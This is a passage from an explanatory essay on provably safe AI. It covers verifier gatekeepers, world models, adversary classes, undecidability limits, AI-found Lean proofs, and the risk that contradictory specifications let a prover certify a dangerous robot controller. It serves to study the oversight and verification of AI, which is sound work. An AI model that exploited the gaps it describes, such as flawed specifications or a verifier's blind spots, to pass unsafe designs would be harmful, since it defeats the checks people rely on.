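Neither term can be negative, so the distance x from the resting point can never exceed √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 100 N/m and an energy of 0.5 joules, the weight stays within 10 cm forever unless someone pushes it. Proving this doesn't require calculating the weight's path. The proof for the braking robot works in the same way. Both proofs depend on finding a quantity that limits the motion, but nobody has found a quantity that shows whether a virus is harmless.

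The same approach reduces the need for exact starting data. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model should allow a set of possible human behaviours and that the verifier should check every one. A warehouse robot can keep a safe distance using a person's rough location and the speed at which people can walk, without a map of the person's brain. Dickson's objection about measurement is therefore much stronger for DNA than for collisions. However, a robot that allows for everything a person might do has to keep farther away.

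Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can become a serious danger, accurate models must be possible, because a dangerous AI would need to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans. This argument is less convincing because the verifier's model has to cover every harmful plan, while the AI needs only one that works. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that people cannot audit. A household robot can also injure someone without any plan, for example by scalding them.

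### Bridges, opponents and narrower rules

Omohundro pointed to the world's five million bridges. Engineers design them with tested rules, and they rarely fall. An AI could design a bridge and prove that the design follows the same rules, so nobody would have to trust the AI.

One critic answered that bridge design rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall, the critic said, could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that current rules are too weak to stop such a designer, and wants proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of opponents.

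Someone still has to specify the class, which is difficult even without an opponent. In 2024, a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Omohundro cites the accident as an example of what better design could prevent. Another participant in the debate asked how anyone would prove that a ship cannot lose power. In a circuit diagram, the power supply never fails, and a model of every atom in the generator is far too large to use. Any model in between leaves out some causes of failure, and a proof cannot show which omitted causes matter.

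Omohundro proposed a simpler specification for DNA synthesis machines. A machine would refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an approving body, and it would erase its keys if anyone tampered with it. This is a strong reply, because engineers can state the rule exactly and check it without modelling the human body or predicting whether a sequence is harmful. The approving body would still have to judge harm, and the proof would cover only whether the machine obeys its decisions.

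Others defended the proposal, pointing out that the guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of failure instead of a promise that nothing will go wrong. Dickson replied that such a limit helps little against an attacker looking for a weakness, or where a single failure would be a disaster. But a low, well-founded limit would be very valuable for cars and robot arms, which mostly face accidents.

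Ammann largely accepts Dickson's point about portability. In the plan, two questions remain open research problems. One is how to give outsiders good reason to believe that a proof describes the system in question, and the other is how to let them check the proof without seeing confidential designs. The Ariane 5 accident came from this kind of mismatch between assumptions and the real system. A certificate could make the assumptions explicit, but the buyer would still have to compare them with the real machine.

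### What undecidability rules out

Some critics object that computer science has already proved a general verifier impossible. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether the program will ever stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and then does the opposite of the result, running forever if the result is "it stops" and stopping if the result is "it runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about that program, so it cannot exist.

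The result also applies to safety. A robot could be built to stand still while it runs some program and to drive into a wall if the program stops. A gatekeeper that could always tell whether such a robot would hit the wall could also tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

This rules out a single procedure that always gives a correct yes or no for every possible system. A gatekeeper doesn't need one, because it can reject any system for which it finds no proof, including some safe ones, just as a safety layer may reject safe actions. It can also always check a finished proof, since a proof has a finite number of steps. Omohundro answers the objection by saying that engineers can design systems so that their safety is provable, and decades of practice support this. No general procedure can decide the safety of every system that combines software with physics, yet researchers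 have proved particular models of trains and robots safe. Limits on memory or running time can also make the calculation possible in principle, but it may still take too long.

A safe system can lack a proof of its safety, although Omohundro also claimed otherwise, citing Gödel's completeness theorem. That theorem guarantees proofs only for statements that are true in every mathematical structure that fits the axioms. Suppose a robot searches for a contradiction in the gatekeeper's own axioms and drives into a wall if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the robot never moves. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency, so the gatekeeper can never approve the robot. This robot has no practical use, and engineers can nearly always choose a design that is easier to verify.

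### What AI theorem proving changes

Until recently, the work of finding proofs was a strong practical objection. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that proving even fairly simple properties of software took highly specialised work, and they hoped that AI would do most of it. Omohundro cited experts who expected that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as someone with a doctorate.

AI has since gone well beyond that. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that Lean's community certified it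 as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Reading the proof at one line per second would take a person more than six months nonstop, but mathematicians only need to read the short statement of the theorem, because the checker verifies the rest. The gatekeeper relies on the same division of labour.

The proof does much less to answer Dickson, who had already accepted that AI would probably help with proofs and saw the main difficulty in the models and specifications. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, and mathematicians agree on what it means. To state that a care robot is safe in someone's flat, engineers need a model of the robot, the furniture and the people, as well as a definition of harm, and a proof checker can't verify that these are right.

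Better proof search can make mistakes in a model more dangerous. Suppose a model assumes both that a robot always brakes at 3 m/s² or more and that it never brakes at more than 2 m/s². No braking robot fits both assumptions, so every claim about a braking robot is true in the model, including that it stops instantly. A powerful prover may find such a contradiction and use it to certify a dangerous controller. Engineers can guard against this by checking that the model allows the movements they have recorded from the real robot. Ammann expects that as proof search improves, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is developing tools to help people audit them.

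AI can help with this part too, though the evidence is weaker. LabGuard's language model usually got the exact condition wrong when it translated safety rules from an unfamiliar kind of source. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also look for cases in which two possible specifications disagree. For example, a robot that hands out medicine could be given the rule "never let the patient take a double dose" or the rule "never hand out two doses within four hours". The rules seem equivalent, but only the first would let the robot immediately replace a pill the patient dropped on the floor. An AI could find that case, but a doctor would have to decide whether the robot should replace the pill.
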